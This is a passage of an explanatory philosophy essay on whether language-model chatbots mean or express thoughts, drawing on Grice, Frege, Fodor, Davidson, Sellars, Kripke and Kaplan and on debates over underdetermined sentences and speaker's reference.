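# Whether a System That Produces Words Expresses Thoughts

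## Saying something and expressing a thought

Someone types "What is the capital of Spain?" into a chatbot, and the reply reads "Madrid is the capital of Spain." A chatbot is a program built around a language model, which is a neural network that engineers train to predict text and then, usually, to answer questions, reason or carry out tasks. Philosophers of language argued about the relation between words and the thoughts behind them long before such programs existed, and mostly they could take a speaker for granted. With the reply about Madrid they can't. Four questions, which tend to get a single "yes" when a person is talking, need separate answers:

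- Is the reply an English sentence, with the meaning that sentence usually has?
- Has anyone, or anything, said something with it?
- Did anyone mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain?
- Is there a thought that the words express?

The answers can differ even for people. Suppose a child who knows no English reads the sentence aloud off a card. The sentence is English, but the child isn't expressing a thought about Madrid, and it is unclear whether the child has *said* that Madrid is the capital. Stone and Stojnić (2026) remark in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a wave that happened to scratch the shape "Spain" in wet sand would not have produced an English word. They defend the view that the Madrid reply is a true English sentence, but set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by it.

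### Contents and thoughts

The content of a sentence is what it represents as being so, and it makes the sentence true or false. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid es la capital de España" have the same content. Mental states have contents too. Someone who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain is in a state with the same content as those sentences. Philosophers usually call a content a proposition, and they expect propositions to fill several roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) lists being the primary bearers of truth and falsity, the objects of belief and doubt, what that-clauses refer to, and the meanings of sentences. It also quotes David Lewis's suspicion that these requirements conflict.

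*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) uses "thought" to mean a mental state that has a content. The German logician Frege, in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, a selection from manuscripts of 1897 to 1919, uses it to mean the sense of a declarative sentence, the part of its content that can be true or false. He foresaw the objection that a thought is a private, mental act of thinking, and maintained that thoughts in his sense belong to no individual mind and that people grasp them rather than make them.

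Frege used "thought" to mean a content. In his vocabulary, any declarative sentence with its usual sense expresses a thought, whoever or whatever wrote it, so a chatbot expresses a thought whenever it produces such a sentence. If a thought is instead a mental state, it doesn't follow from a chatbot's producing English sentences that it expresses thoughts, because expressing a thought then means producing words because one is in a mental state whose content one uses the words to convey.

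Frege also separated the content of a sentence from the act of asserting it. For him, to judge is to recognise inwardly that a thought is true, and to assert is to communicate that recognition. Someone who says "If Madrid is the capital of Spain, the embassy is there" does not assert that Madrid is the capital, though the sentence contains that content. A sentence can therefore have a content that nobody puts forward. *What is said* is the content that a speaker counts as having put forward with a sentence on an occasion.

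It is easy to work out what that content would be for the Madrid sentence. It is harder if the user then asks about the city and the reply is "It's quite big", which could mean big for a Spanish city or big for a capital. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem with "tall". A five-year-old of 130 centimetres is tall for his age but short for a human being, and they hold that the speaker's intention generally settles which comparison counts. If neither an intention nor anything else settles it, the words may be good English, but no one has said anything definite.

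### Grice's definition of speaker meaning

Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to get across, whether or not the words themselves mean it. Most later work starts from the definition that the British philosopher Grice gave in *Meaning* (1957). Grice first set aside the sense in which spots mean measles. Nobody can say "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" without contradiction. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, but one can add without contradiction that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called meaning that allows for such mistakes non-natural. This is the relevant kind for chatbots, whose output is sometimes false.

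The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* lays the definition out in clauses. A speaker means that *p* by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, the speaker intends

- (a) the utterance to bring the audience to believe that *p*;
- (b) the audience to recognise intention (a);
- (c) that recognition to be the audience's reason for believing that *p*.

In the encyclopedia's everyday example, Anne says, "I know where the keys are." If she is talking to a housemate, then by clause (a) she intends him to come to believe that she knows where the keys are.

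Clause (b) adds that she intends him to recognize this intention. Grice included it to rule out cases like that of a man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene to make the detective believe its owner is the murderer. The man hides his intention, so he hasn't told the detective anything.

By clause (c), Anne intends her housemate to believe her *because* he sees that she is trying to inform him. If she openly jingled the keys in her pocket instead, the noise would convince him, whatever he thought she was trying to do. Grice's example is a photograph of a man being too familiar with someone's wife. The photograph convinces the husband by itself, but a drawing of the same scene convinces him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle. So only the person who shows him the drawing means something by it.

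A communicative intention is an intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. An intention need not be a conscious plan, so someone talking about keys can have a communicative intention without consciously thinking all this through. Grice himself said he did not want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". A chatbot's lack of a conscious plan would therefore not be enough to show that it fails to meet the definition.

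The definition also fits some human speech poorly. A student who tells an examiner that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815 doesn't intend the examiner to acquire a belief that the examiner already has. An employee who announces train departures over a loudspeaker may not care what any passenger believes. Both seem to mean what they say. These cases, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects, cast doubt on clause (a) and make it a poor test of chatbots if applied strictly. The important question is whether a chatbot has any audience-directed intention of roughly this sort.

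Grice wanted to treat "x meant something" as roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x", but traffic lights, which are machines, didn't fit easily. The change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, yet it sounds wrong to say that somebody (the Corporation, he suggests) meant this by that particular change. He concluded only that there seems to be some reference to somebody's intentions in the background.

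For older text-producing machines, the designers' decisions explain quite well why the text has meaning. The engineers of an automatic station sign, for example, decide which words go with which facts about the trains, and the sign gets its meaning from those decisions. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots are different, because no designer decides which words should convey which information.

### How a language model produces a sentence

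A language model works with tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the network first turns each token into a generic vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes into every vector a weighted share of information from other tokens in the text, with larger weights for those that matter more in the context. The vectors for "capital" in "Spain's capital" and "the bank's capital" start out alike, but attention makes them different.

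From the vectors it ends up with, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

After the question about Spain, the probabilities for the first token of the reply might look like this. The figures are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Madrid | 0.80 |
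| The | 0.15 |
| It | 0.03 |
| Barcelona | 0.005 |
| all others together | 0.015 |

The software then samples one token at random according to the probabilities, often after a setting has sharpened or flattened them. It adds that token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. With these figures, about fifteen replies in a hundred would begin with "The" and probably continue "capital of Spain is Madrid", which has the same content in other words. About one in two hundred would begin with "Barcelona" and very likely be false. The list of probabilities doesn't show that the first is a change of wording and the second a change of content. Researchers can investigate separately whether anything inside the network distinguishes the two.

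Training makes the probabilities useful. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, so that it better predicts the next token across a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. It might well follow the question about Spain with a question about Portugal. In posttraining, engineers turn the base model into a chatbot by training it on examples of prompts with suitable responses, and then on human rankings of responses, so that it favours output that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models are then trained to write out a chain of reasoning before the answer.

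To conclude that there can't be a thought behind "Madrid" because the machine only predicts tokens is to commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference leaves out posttraining, which optimises the network for things other than prediction, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The same reasoning would imply that, because natural selection shaped the eye, all an eye does is leave descendants. Rejecting the inference doesn't establish that there is a thought behind "Madrid".

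### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić set out the difficulty as three claims. Each has a good deal going for it, and at least one has to be false:

1. Chatbot talk is meaningful.
2. Chatbot talk is meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Nearly every user assumes that chatbot talk is meaningful. Stone and Stojnić cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days, got almost a dozen names, and enrolled his children in one of them. Complaints rest on the same assumption. A critic who objects that a chatbot has invented a quotation is treating its output as a false claim about a text.

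The requirement of communicative intentions comes from Grice and from later philosophers who gave intentions a larger role. On a widespread view, the speaker's intention determines even which word the speaker has produced, "racket" the noise or "racket" the sports equipment, as well as what "that" and "there" refer to. On this view, it is unclear whether sounds or marks produced without such intentions are words that can be interpreted at all.

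Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots lack such intentions because of how they work. Training rewards particular texts in particular contexts, and nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts that convey a given content. A system might, for instance, have acquired a preference for the word "yes", whatever it affirms. The rewards also track what paid raters tended to prefer, not what the present user believes, let alone what the user believes *by recognising an intention*. This is a serious argument, but it mostly relies on inferring what the trained system lacks from the training objective, which is the kind of inference Millière and Buckner warn about. Stone and Stojnić also vary in how firmly they state their conclusion. At one point they write that chatbots "may well lack" the relevant desires and intentions, and in summing up they claim "strong reasons" to think that chatbots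 have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that chatbot talk is meaningful. They argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them, premises close to the other two claims. They accept that the output seems meaningful and that people can acquire true beliefs from it. Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement of intentions, because on their account words carry their conventional meaning whatever the producer has in mind. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose book supplied the Madrid example, reject the claim that chatbots have no communicative intentions, and hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) divides the field by the kind of meaning at stake, into five positions that differ over whether models grasp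 only relations among words or also what words refer to, and how they do so.

None of the three ways out settles whether the Madrid reply expresses a thought. Dropping the requirement of intentions allows the sentence to have a meaning but leaves open whether there is a thought behind it. The other two depend on whether chatbots have intentions, which nobody can decide without an account of what it is to have one. Interpretationists hold that having a belief or an intention consists in being best understood as having it, so a chatbot's behaviour could be enough. Others require an inner state with its own content. For them, the claim about intentions depends on what is inside the network, so they don't have to choose in advance which of the three claims to reject.

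Millière and Buckner would first look for a representation, meaning a state that carries information about something, guides what the system does, and can be wrong. They treat whether a system with representations also has beliefs and desires as a further question. Even a speaker with both a belief and an intention to communicate need not be expressing a thought. A liar who tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain intends to communicate this but believes something else. A language model might contain a state that represents Madrid as the capital, yet output "Madrid" because of some other feature of the prompt. Its words would then match the state without expressing it.

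## Sentences that say less than the speaker thinks

Even an honest speaker's words usually leave out part of the thought behind them. Frege gave the present tense as an example in *The Thought* (1918), where "thought" again means a content. Someone who finds an undated note reading "The bridge is closed" understands the words but can't tell which day the writer meant. The reader has to know when the writer wrote the note to grasp the thought, and Frege concluded that the time is part of how a speaker expresses a thought. The word "today" also depends on the time, and a speaker who wants to express the same thought a day later has to replace it with "yesterday".

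Frege had more trouble with the word "I". In his example, Dr Gustav Lauben says "I was wounded", and Leo Peter later says "Dr Gustav Lauben was wounded". Rudolph Lingens hears both remarks but doesn't know that Dr Lauben made the first. Lingens could believe one and doubt the other, so Frege held that the two sentences express different thoughts, although the same event makes both true. He added that each person is aware of himself in a way nobody else is aware of him. Lauben can't pass on a thought that involves this awareness. To tell other people about his wound, he has to use "I" in a sense they can grasp, perhaps "the person who is speaking to you now". If Frege is right, Lauben's "I was wounded" conveys a different thought from the one he has when he thinks about himself.

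In these cases the sentence at least contains an "I" or a tense, so a hearer knows what to look for. The American philosopher John Perry described a case without such a sign in *Thought without Representation* (1986). His son looks out of a window in Palo Alto and says "It's raining." Rain falls in some places and not in others, so nobody can decide whether the boy is right without a place to check. The place is Palo Alto, but no part of the sentence stands for it. Perry called such a part of the content an unarticulated constituent.

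Underdetermination occurs when a sentence's fixed meaning does not settle which content a speaker is using it to express. It is very common. In *Thought, Language and the Argument from Explicitness*, Vicente and Martínez-Manrique list ordinary sentences that show it, including "All the students have gone on strike" (which students?), "The chair is broken" (which chair?) and "Peter is small" (small for what?). People answer such questions so easily that they rarely notice them.

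### Four accounts of "It's raining"

Philosophers agree that the boy is thinking about rain in Palo Alto. They disagree about how much of that thought his words carry.

| Account | What the words provide | How Palo Alto comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | Rain at a place *x* | Context gives *x* a value |
| Minimal content | A complete content about rain, with no place | Hearers infer it as something further that the boy means |
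| Enriched content | A partial guide to the content | Context adds it to what the boy says |
| Incomplete content | A fragment, neither true nor false | Hearers complete the fragment |

Jason Stanley, who defends hidden variables, would keep the place in the grammar. On his view the sentence contains an unpronounced element that stands for a place, much as "there" does. His evidence comes from longer sentences. "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" can mean that it rains each time wherever John happens to be. Write *L*(*t*) for "John lights a cigarette at time *t*" and *p*(*t*) for the place where he does so. Then the sentence means

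$$\forall t\,\bigl(L(t) \rightarrow \text{Rain}(t, p(t))\bigr)$$

Here the place varies with the time. Stanley argues that "every time" could make the place vary only if the sentence contained something for it to act on. If the long sentence has a variable for a place, the short one presumably has one too.

Vicente and Martínez-Manrique object that this argument produces too many variables. One can also construct a sentence that generalises over shades of green, so the same reasoning would put a hidden variable for shade into "Your eyes are green", which seems to mean only that the eyes are green. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the sentence has a slot, not what fills it. Someone with perfect English who knew nothing about the boy's whereabouts could tell from the grammar that the sentence concerns some place, but not that the place is Palo Alto.

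In *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore argue that Perry's case is inconclusive at best and that "It's raining" has a complete, location-neutral content. On their view, hearers look for a location because they care about things that depend on it, such as whether they get wet, whether carrots grow and whether roads become slippery. Emma Borg similarly holds that hearers start from the literal content, notice that a cooperative speaker is unlikely to mean only that, and infer the rest.

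This minimal content is very different from the boy's thought. If it is true whenever rain is falling anywhere, the boy would have put forward something true even on a dry morning. Minimalists accept this because they don't think the literal content of a sentence has to be what anyone wants to communicate with it. Cappelen and Lepore go further in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), and hold that a speaker says indefinitely many things with one utterance, and that the minimal content is only one of them.

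François Recanati and Robyn Carston think that what the boy says is that it's raining in Palo Alto. On their account, context can fill slots in the grammar and can also add material for which the grammar has no slot. *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* reproduces a story Recanati uses to support this. Rain has become extremely rare, and detectors all over the territory set off a single bell in a monitoring room, where a light on a board shows which detector was triggered. After weeks of drought, the bell rings. A weatherman in the next room, who can't see the board, shouts "It's raining!"

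The weatherman has no particular place in mind, yet his shout is acceptable. Recanati concludes that the grammar of "rain" doesn't require a place, so when a speaker does have one in mind, enrichment supplies it. The case is suggestive, but Stanley could answer that the weatherman's place is the whole territory. A hidden variable could still stand for a place that large.

Kent Bach rejects an assumption he finds in the other accounts, that every declarative sentence free of words like "I" and "now" expresses a proposition. In *The excluded middle*, Bach (2007) holds that some express only a "propositional radical", an incomplete content. His example is "Steel isn't strong enough". Steel might be strong enough for a bridge but not for a cable into space, and until someone supplies a purpose there is nothing to be true or false. In *From the strange to the bizarre* he mocks the minimalist habit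 of repeating that "John is ready" expresses the proposition that John is ready, because he thinks it doesn't express a proposition at all. Bach also denies that context completes the sentence's meaning. He thinks a hearer works out what the speaker meant, while the sentence itself remains incomplete.

Cappelen and Lepore reply in *Kent Bach on Minimalism for Dummies* that no argument in their book depends on every sentence expressing a proposition, and that they never claimed to have ruled out exceptions. This narrows the dispute to which sentences are exceptions. "Steel isn't strong enough" intuitively seems a much better candidate than "It's raining", since we can at least say what rain in no particular place would be.

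Some of the remaining disagreement is over the label "what is said". Vicente and Martínez-Manrique point out that followers of Grice treat the enriched content as speaker meaning, while in Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, the tradition in which Carston works, it usually counts as what is said. But on all four accounts, someone who knew all of English grammar and the whole dictionary would still not know that the boy was thinking of Palo Alto. Something besides the words has to settle that, and for a person the two obvious candidates are the speaker's intention and the speaker's surroundings. Whether a chatbot has either is contentious, and some philosophers infer that its pronouns and adjectives often have no definite content.

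### When no single content is meant

Ray Buchanan argues in *A Puzzle about Meaning and Communication* (2010) that even the speaker does not always have one definite proposition in mind. Chet, who is getting ready for a party, tells his friend Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He doesn't mean every beer in the world, but he might mean every beer they bought for the party, every beer in the apartment, or every beer the guests are going to drink. These are different propositions, since a forgotten bottle at the back of a cupboard would make the second false but might leave the others true.

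Chet needn't have chosen among them. If Tim asked which he meant, Chet could reasonably say that he hadn't thought about it. Tim understands Chet as long as he comes away with any one of the suitable candidates. It would be strange to tell him that he had misunderstood because he thought of the apartment and not the shopping. Buchanan concludes that Chet means a type of proposition with several acceptable instances, rather than a proposition.

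Chet probably doesn't mean all the candidate propositions at once, since he may never have thought of some of them and would hardly accept that he has made three claims about beer. Buchanan's conclusion seems right for this kind of case. If people can mean something without meaning exactly one thing, then a handful of equally good readings of a chatbot's sentence doesn't by itself show that the chatbot means nothing. Chet's sentence still differs from one for which nothing rules out the beers in another city, because his few candidates would all serve his purpose.

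### Fodor's argument that thought has content first

In *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001), Jerry Fodor drew a much larger conclusion from inexplicit sentences. He asked whether sentences get their content from the thoughts they express, or thoughts get theirs from sentences. He meant which explains the other, not which came first in history or comes first in childhood.

His answer depends on compositionality. A system is compositional if the content of each complex item comes from the contents of its parts and their arrangement. Fodor had long argued that only compositionality explains two facts about speakers and thinkers. The first, productivity, is that people can understand sentences they have never met before. Krempel (2019), in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?*, gives the example "Twenty blue monkeys dance tango in Japan". The second, systematicity,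 is that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Both facts would be mysterious if people learned sentences one by one, as a tourist does from a phrase book.

As Krempel reconstructs it, the argument of 2001 goes roughly like this:

1. Either sentences get their content from thoughts, or thoughts get theirs from sentences.
2. Whichever has content in the first instance must be compositional.
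3. A compositional system must be explicit: the parts of a sentence or thought have to correspond exactly to the parts of its content.
4. The content of a sentence is the content of the thought it expresses.
5. Sentences often lack parts that the thoughts they express have.
6. So language isn't compositional (from 3, 4 and 5).
7. So thought has content in the first instance, and language borrows it (from 1, 2 and 6).

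Fodor gives the example of someone who is asked the time and answers, "It is three o'clock." The speaker thinks that it is three in the afternoon where they are, but the sentence doesn't mention the afternoon or the place. At night, the same words would express a different thought. Fodor maintains that a thought can't leave out any of its content in this way, because "a thought just is its content".

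### Where the argument goes wrong

Krempel mainly objects that the argument is circular. Step 4 already explains the content of a sentence by the content of a thought, and a philosopher who believes that language has content first has no reason to accept that step. She can say that "It is three o'clock" means that it is three o'clock, a content with as many parts as the sentence, and that the detail about the afternoon belongs to something other than the sentence's content. The claim that a thought is its own content is also circular, because it holds only if thoughts don't get their content from anything outside them, such as sentences, which is what Fodor set out to prove.

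Fodor defends step 4 by calling it preposterous to suppose that a sentence and the thought it expresses have different contents. But Cappelen and Lepore hold that a sentence about rain can be location-neutral while the thought it expresses is about a location. Their view may have other faults, but it isn't preposterous, so the circularity charge succeeds. Krempel notes that this doesn't make Fodor's conclusion false. Language may well get its content from thought, but compositionality doesn't show that it does.

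Step 3 is doubtful as well. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique observe that a language must be compositional to be explicit, but that compositionality isn't enough. If "bank" has two meanings, strict rules of combination will yield a sentence with two meanings, so the sentence is underdetermined even though the rules work.

Denying that English is compositional also damages Fodor's earlier case for a compositional "language of thought". In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn argued by analogy that because compositionality explains why English is productive and systematic, and thought is productive and systematic too, thought is also compositional. If English has these features without being compositional, the analogy no longer supports that conclusion. Fodor later suggested that the productivity of language merely derives from that of thought. Krempel replies that the connection between "John loves Mary"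 and "Mary loves John" surely has something to do with their shared words and grammar. Krempel adds that thoughts could be explicit without being compositional, if each were a unit with no parts.

In one case, thought also seems to leave things out, as speech does. Perry imagined the inhabitants of Z-land, who never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When one of them sees rain and says so, the others fetch their umbrellas. Their belief is true if it's raining in Z-land and false otherwise. But they have never needed to distinguish Z-land from anywhere else, so nothing in their heads has to stand for it. Z-land is part of the truth conditions of their belief because they live and act there.

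Lenny Clapp argued in 2012 that thoughts are not always explicit about what would make them true, so Fodor's case against language counts against thought too. Krempel replies that Fodor uses "the content of a thought" to mean the thought itself, not its truth conditions, so an unmentioned place isn't missing from the content. This defence is consistent, but most people in this debate understand content as what makes a thought true or false, and on that understanding the Z-landers' thoughts are inexplicit.

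Vicente and Martínez-Manrique keep a more modest argument that doesn't mention compositionality. Whatever people think *in* has to be explicit, natural languages aren't explicit, and so people don't think in natural languages. They support the first premise with a regress. Suppose someone thinks in English and the words "It's three o'clock" go through her head. Something has to connect those words with the afternoon. If it is another inexplicit sentence, that sentence needs interpreting too, so the process must eventually end in something that needs no interpretation.

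They are arguing against Peter Carruthers, who once held that people do much of their thinking in their own language. He relied on introspection and on experiments in which people found it harder to combine a direction with a colour ("to the right of the short red wall") while doing a verbal task. By 2006 he had come to think that thinking ultimately takes place in some other medium, apparently because of something like this argument. The Z-landers pose a problem for the argument, because the regress might end in a way of living and acting that determines the missing place without any inner representation of it.

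### The case for dependence on language

One can reject Fodor's argument and still believe that thought comes first, so the view that language comes first needs its own support. Frege is hard to cite in support of either view, because he believed that contents exist whether or not anyone puts them into words, but also that human beings need language or other symbols to think them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* describes his work as a continuous struggle against the distortions that language imposes on thought. He could have avoided that struggle if people could grasp their thoughts without language.

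Donald Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others. He started from the idea that beliefs come in large groups. Nobody can wonder whether a gun is loaded without believing many other things, for instance that a gun is a weapon and a fairly lasting physical object. His main argument was that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that they could be mistaken, which takes the concept of a belief. He thought people get that concept from interpreting one another's talk, because an interpreter has to allow that a speaker sometimes believes something false.

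The step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief is doubtful. A toddler who looks for a ball under the sofa where it rolled seems to believe it's there, whether or not she knows what a belief is. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique mention that cognitive psychology has successfully explained the behaviour of infants and animals without language, and that there is evidence children need general concepts and some ability to read other minds before they can learn words. Davidson doubted that animals have such beliefs. People say a dog knows that its master is home, but if the master is also the president of the bank, there seems to be no way to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. Davidson took this as a sign that the dog has no definite belief of the kind that people have. But Chet doesn't have exactly one proposition in mind either, and no one would infer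 that he isn't thinking about beer.

Davidson thought that neither language nor thought could be fully explained in terms of the other, and that neither had priority. Step 1 of Fodor's argument leaves out this possibility.

Wilfrid Sellars came closer to putting language first. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he told a story about people who have a public language but no notion of inner thoughts. A genius named Jones proposes that they behave intelligently even when silent because episodes rather like speech occur inside them, and that these episodes cause their speech. The people learn to describe the episodes as they had always described sentences, as meaning this or that and being true or false. In the story, people understand what it is for a thought to be about something by starting from speech, although thoughts produce speech. Fodor's question and the question of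 what causes a sentence can therefore have different answers.

### Training that begins with words

A language model starts with text. That alone proves nothing about the order of explanation between thought and language, because Fodor, Davidson and Sellars weren't discussing which comes first in time. But their views have very different consequences for such a system.

If Fodor's conclusion is right, the sentences in the training corpus have content because the people who wrote them had thoughts. The model receives only the sentences, which leave out much of what the writers thought. Its output might then have only derived meaning, as a photocopy does. But Fodor's view doesn't rule out that training also produces inner states with content of their own, in which case the model's words would get their content from those states, as people's words do from their thoughts. This could happen despite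 the gaps in the text, because what writers leave unsaid affects what they write next. A report from Wimbledon that reads "It's raining" is likely to mention the covers and the roof next, so a state that tracks the place would help a network predict the continuation.

If Vicente and Martínez-Manrique are right that nothing can think in a medium whose sentences leave part of a thought unstated, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer can't be all of its thinking. The step "that's too small" leaves out what something is too small for, so either something other than the sentence settles this or it remains unsettled.

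On Davidson's view, it wouldn't matter that the words came first. A system could produce flawless English and have no thoughts if it didn't interpret anyone and didn't grasp the difference between being right and wrong. If it had these abilities, it would have thought and language together, and the question of which gave the other its content wouldn't arise.

Sellars's view leaves the most room for a system that starts from words, but it requires more than strings of words. *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) distinguishes moves from one sentence to another, as in inference, from moves into language, as when someone sees red and says "That's red", and moves from language into action. Pretraining on text alone supplies examples of the moves between sentences. Models that also take in images or operate tools have something closer to the other two, and how close is partly an empirical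 question.

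## Saying something other than what one has in mind

Speakers sometimes point at the wrong thing or produce a word they didn't intend, and then the content of their words differs from the content of the thought behind them. This differs from the case of the boy in Palo Alto, who left the place out of "It's raining" but didn't put in a wrong one.

### Pointing at the wrong thing

The philosopher Keith Donnellan discussed a man who meets an unmarried woman and her brother, Mr Jones. Someone has introduced Jones as her husband. The man notices that Jones is attentive and says, "Her husband is kind to her." Donnellan held that the man had said something true, because he used "her husband" to talk about Jones, and Jones is kind to her.

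Saul Kripke took up Donnellan's discussion in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). The semantic reference of an expression is what the words themselves refer to, and the speaker's reference is what the speaker intends to refer to. "Her husband" has no semantic reference here, since the woman has no husband, but the speaker's reference is Jones. So the man may have conveyed a truth about Jones to everyone without having *said* it. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* explain that this extends Grice's notion of speaker meaning to reference. A burglar who tells another "The cops are around the corner" may likewise mean that it's time to leave, though his words don't mean that. Kripke called his own conclusions methodological. He wanted only to point out that someone can succeed in talking about Jones even if his words don't refer to Jones, not to prove Donnellan wrong.

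Unlike the words about the supposed husband, which fit nobody, a speaker's words can fit the wrong thing. David Kaplan described such a case in 1978, and Seltzer reproduces it in a discussion of mistakes in reference. Without turning round, Kaplan points to the place on his wall where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung, and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced it with a picture of Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president. Kaplan concluded that he had said something false about the picture of Agnew, even though he intended to talk about the picture of Carnap. Whoever swapped the pictures would still know what he had wanted to say.

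Kaplan still gave intentions a limited role. A father who points at his son and says "I love that" is also pointing, geometrically, at the boy's jacket, a button on the jacket and the dog behind him. The father's intention picks out the boy from among these. It can't pick out something he isn't pointing at, just as a man who believes he is General de Gaulle can't refer to de Gaulle by saying "I".

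By 1989 Kaplan had changed his mind. Stone and Stojnić quote his later view that a pointing gesture is "a mere externalization" of an inner intention, so that the intention determines what "that" refers to. This view is hard to apply to the picture example because the speaker intends to refer both to the picture of Carnap and to the picture behind him, believing they are the same. If intention determines reference, the theory has to specify which of the two intentions counts.

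Stone and Stojnić give an example in which a speaker's words differ from what he has in mind because he is mistaken about two things. Dr X wants a nurse to know that Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, needs her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9, and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 pm. The doctor was thinking of Mary and six o'clock, but it is now 5 pm, so his words concern Jane and seven o'clock. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at seven can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

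If words had content only when they closely matched an intention, the doctor would have said nothing, and Stone and Stojnić observe that neither he nor the nurse would be happy with that conclusion. In their second example, the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a test on a patient. Stone and Stojnić grant that the nurse is wrong about what the doctor *meant*, but not about what the message said.

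These are good examples of words whose content the speaker didn't intend. But they don't show that words have content when nobody intends anything by them, because in both stories the doctor is trying to tell somebody something.

Some philosophers doubt that semantic reference matters in conversation. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that hearers are only concerned with speaker's reference. When a conversation goes smoothly, they rely on the reference as the speaker presents it, and in a dispute they rely on the reference as they perceived it. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, also writes as a "non-believer" in the distinction between speaker's and semantic reference. On Leth's view, the nurse's defence would amount to "I took you to mean the patient in Room 9." That seems too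 weak, because a nurse who carelessly took the doctor to be pointing at Room 8 could say the same about the patient there, and it would not excuse the mistake. The nurse in the story has a better excuse because the doctor did point at Room 9, whatever anyone perceived.

### Slips of the tongue

The doctor chose suitable words, given what he believed about the rooms and the time. In a slip of the tongue, a speaker's beliefs may be entirely correct and the words still come out wrong. Psychologists explain such slips by dividing speech production into stages, which Stone and Stojnić describe roughly as follows:

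1. **Message.** The speaker forms a message that isn't yet in words and picks out a concept in it to put into words.
2. **Word selection.** The concept activates an entry in the mental lexicon, the speaker's memory store of words. Activation spreads to related entries, so the concept of a dog activates "dog" but also "cat", "bark" and "bone". The most active entry wins.
3. **Sound.** The winning entry sets off further processes that give the word its grammatical form, put its sounds in order, and control the movements of the mouth.

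The stages are mostly automatic and unconscious, and each can produce its own kind of error. The concept of a racket also activates the word "bat", so someone who wants a tennis racket may select the wrong word and ask for a "tennis bat" if "bat" happens to be more active. Someone who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right words but swapped their first sounds.

Kaplan wrote in 1990 that which word someone has uttered depends on intention rather than on resemblance between sounds. If that is right, someone who asks for a "tennis bat", meaning a racket, has said "racket" and pronounced it extraordinarily badly. Stone and Stojnić think the speaker said "bat", because that is the word the speaker selected, intentionally or not. By the same reasoning, someone who utters "fig beet" has said "big feet" and mispronounced it.

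They support this with the example of a quiz contestant who means to answer that cats belong to the family Felidae but, through a slip in word selection, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Because "rats" still means rats, the answer is false rather than meaningless, and the contestant loses the point even if everyone can tell that it was a slip.

The quiz counts against Kaplan, but it doesn't clearly favour selection. Suppose a second contestant did select "cats", but a later slip in pronunciation changed the *c* to an *r*. The quizmaster hears "rats" from both contestants and presumably takes a point off each, yet on Stone and Stojnić's account the second contestant said "cats". They could reply that the quizmaster has misidentified the word, since they distinguish which word someone produced from how anyone can tell. But Kaplan could say the same about the first contestant. If the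 quizmaster's ruling is evidence about which word someone said, it suggests that the audible result matters more than intention or selection.

A better reason to accept that the first speaker said "bat" is that the rest of speech production proceeds as it would for that word. A speaker who makes this slip when asking for several rackets will say "tennis bats", with the plural ending that goes with "bat", and will pronounce it correctly. It is odd to call a word that was retrieved from memory and perfectly pronounced a mangled version of another word. Stone and Stojnić also apply their account of word selection to language models, so the point is relevant beyond slips.

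The contestant's thought was about cats, whichever word they said. They even *expressed* that thought, although the sentence they said had a different content.

### Burge's arthritis patient

So far it has been easy to state what the speaker was thinking. The doctor thought that Mary should receive her medication at six. Such a report combines a verb like "thinks" or "believes" with a "that"-clause, as in "Jill believes that Jack broke his crown", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*. One would expect the "that"-clause to give the content of the belief. Tyler Burge's 1979 thought experiment made philosophers ask what determines that content.

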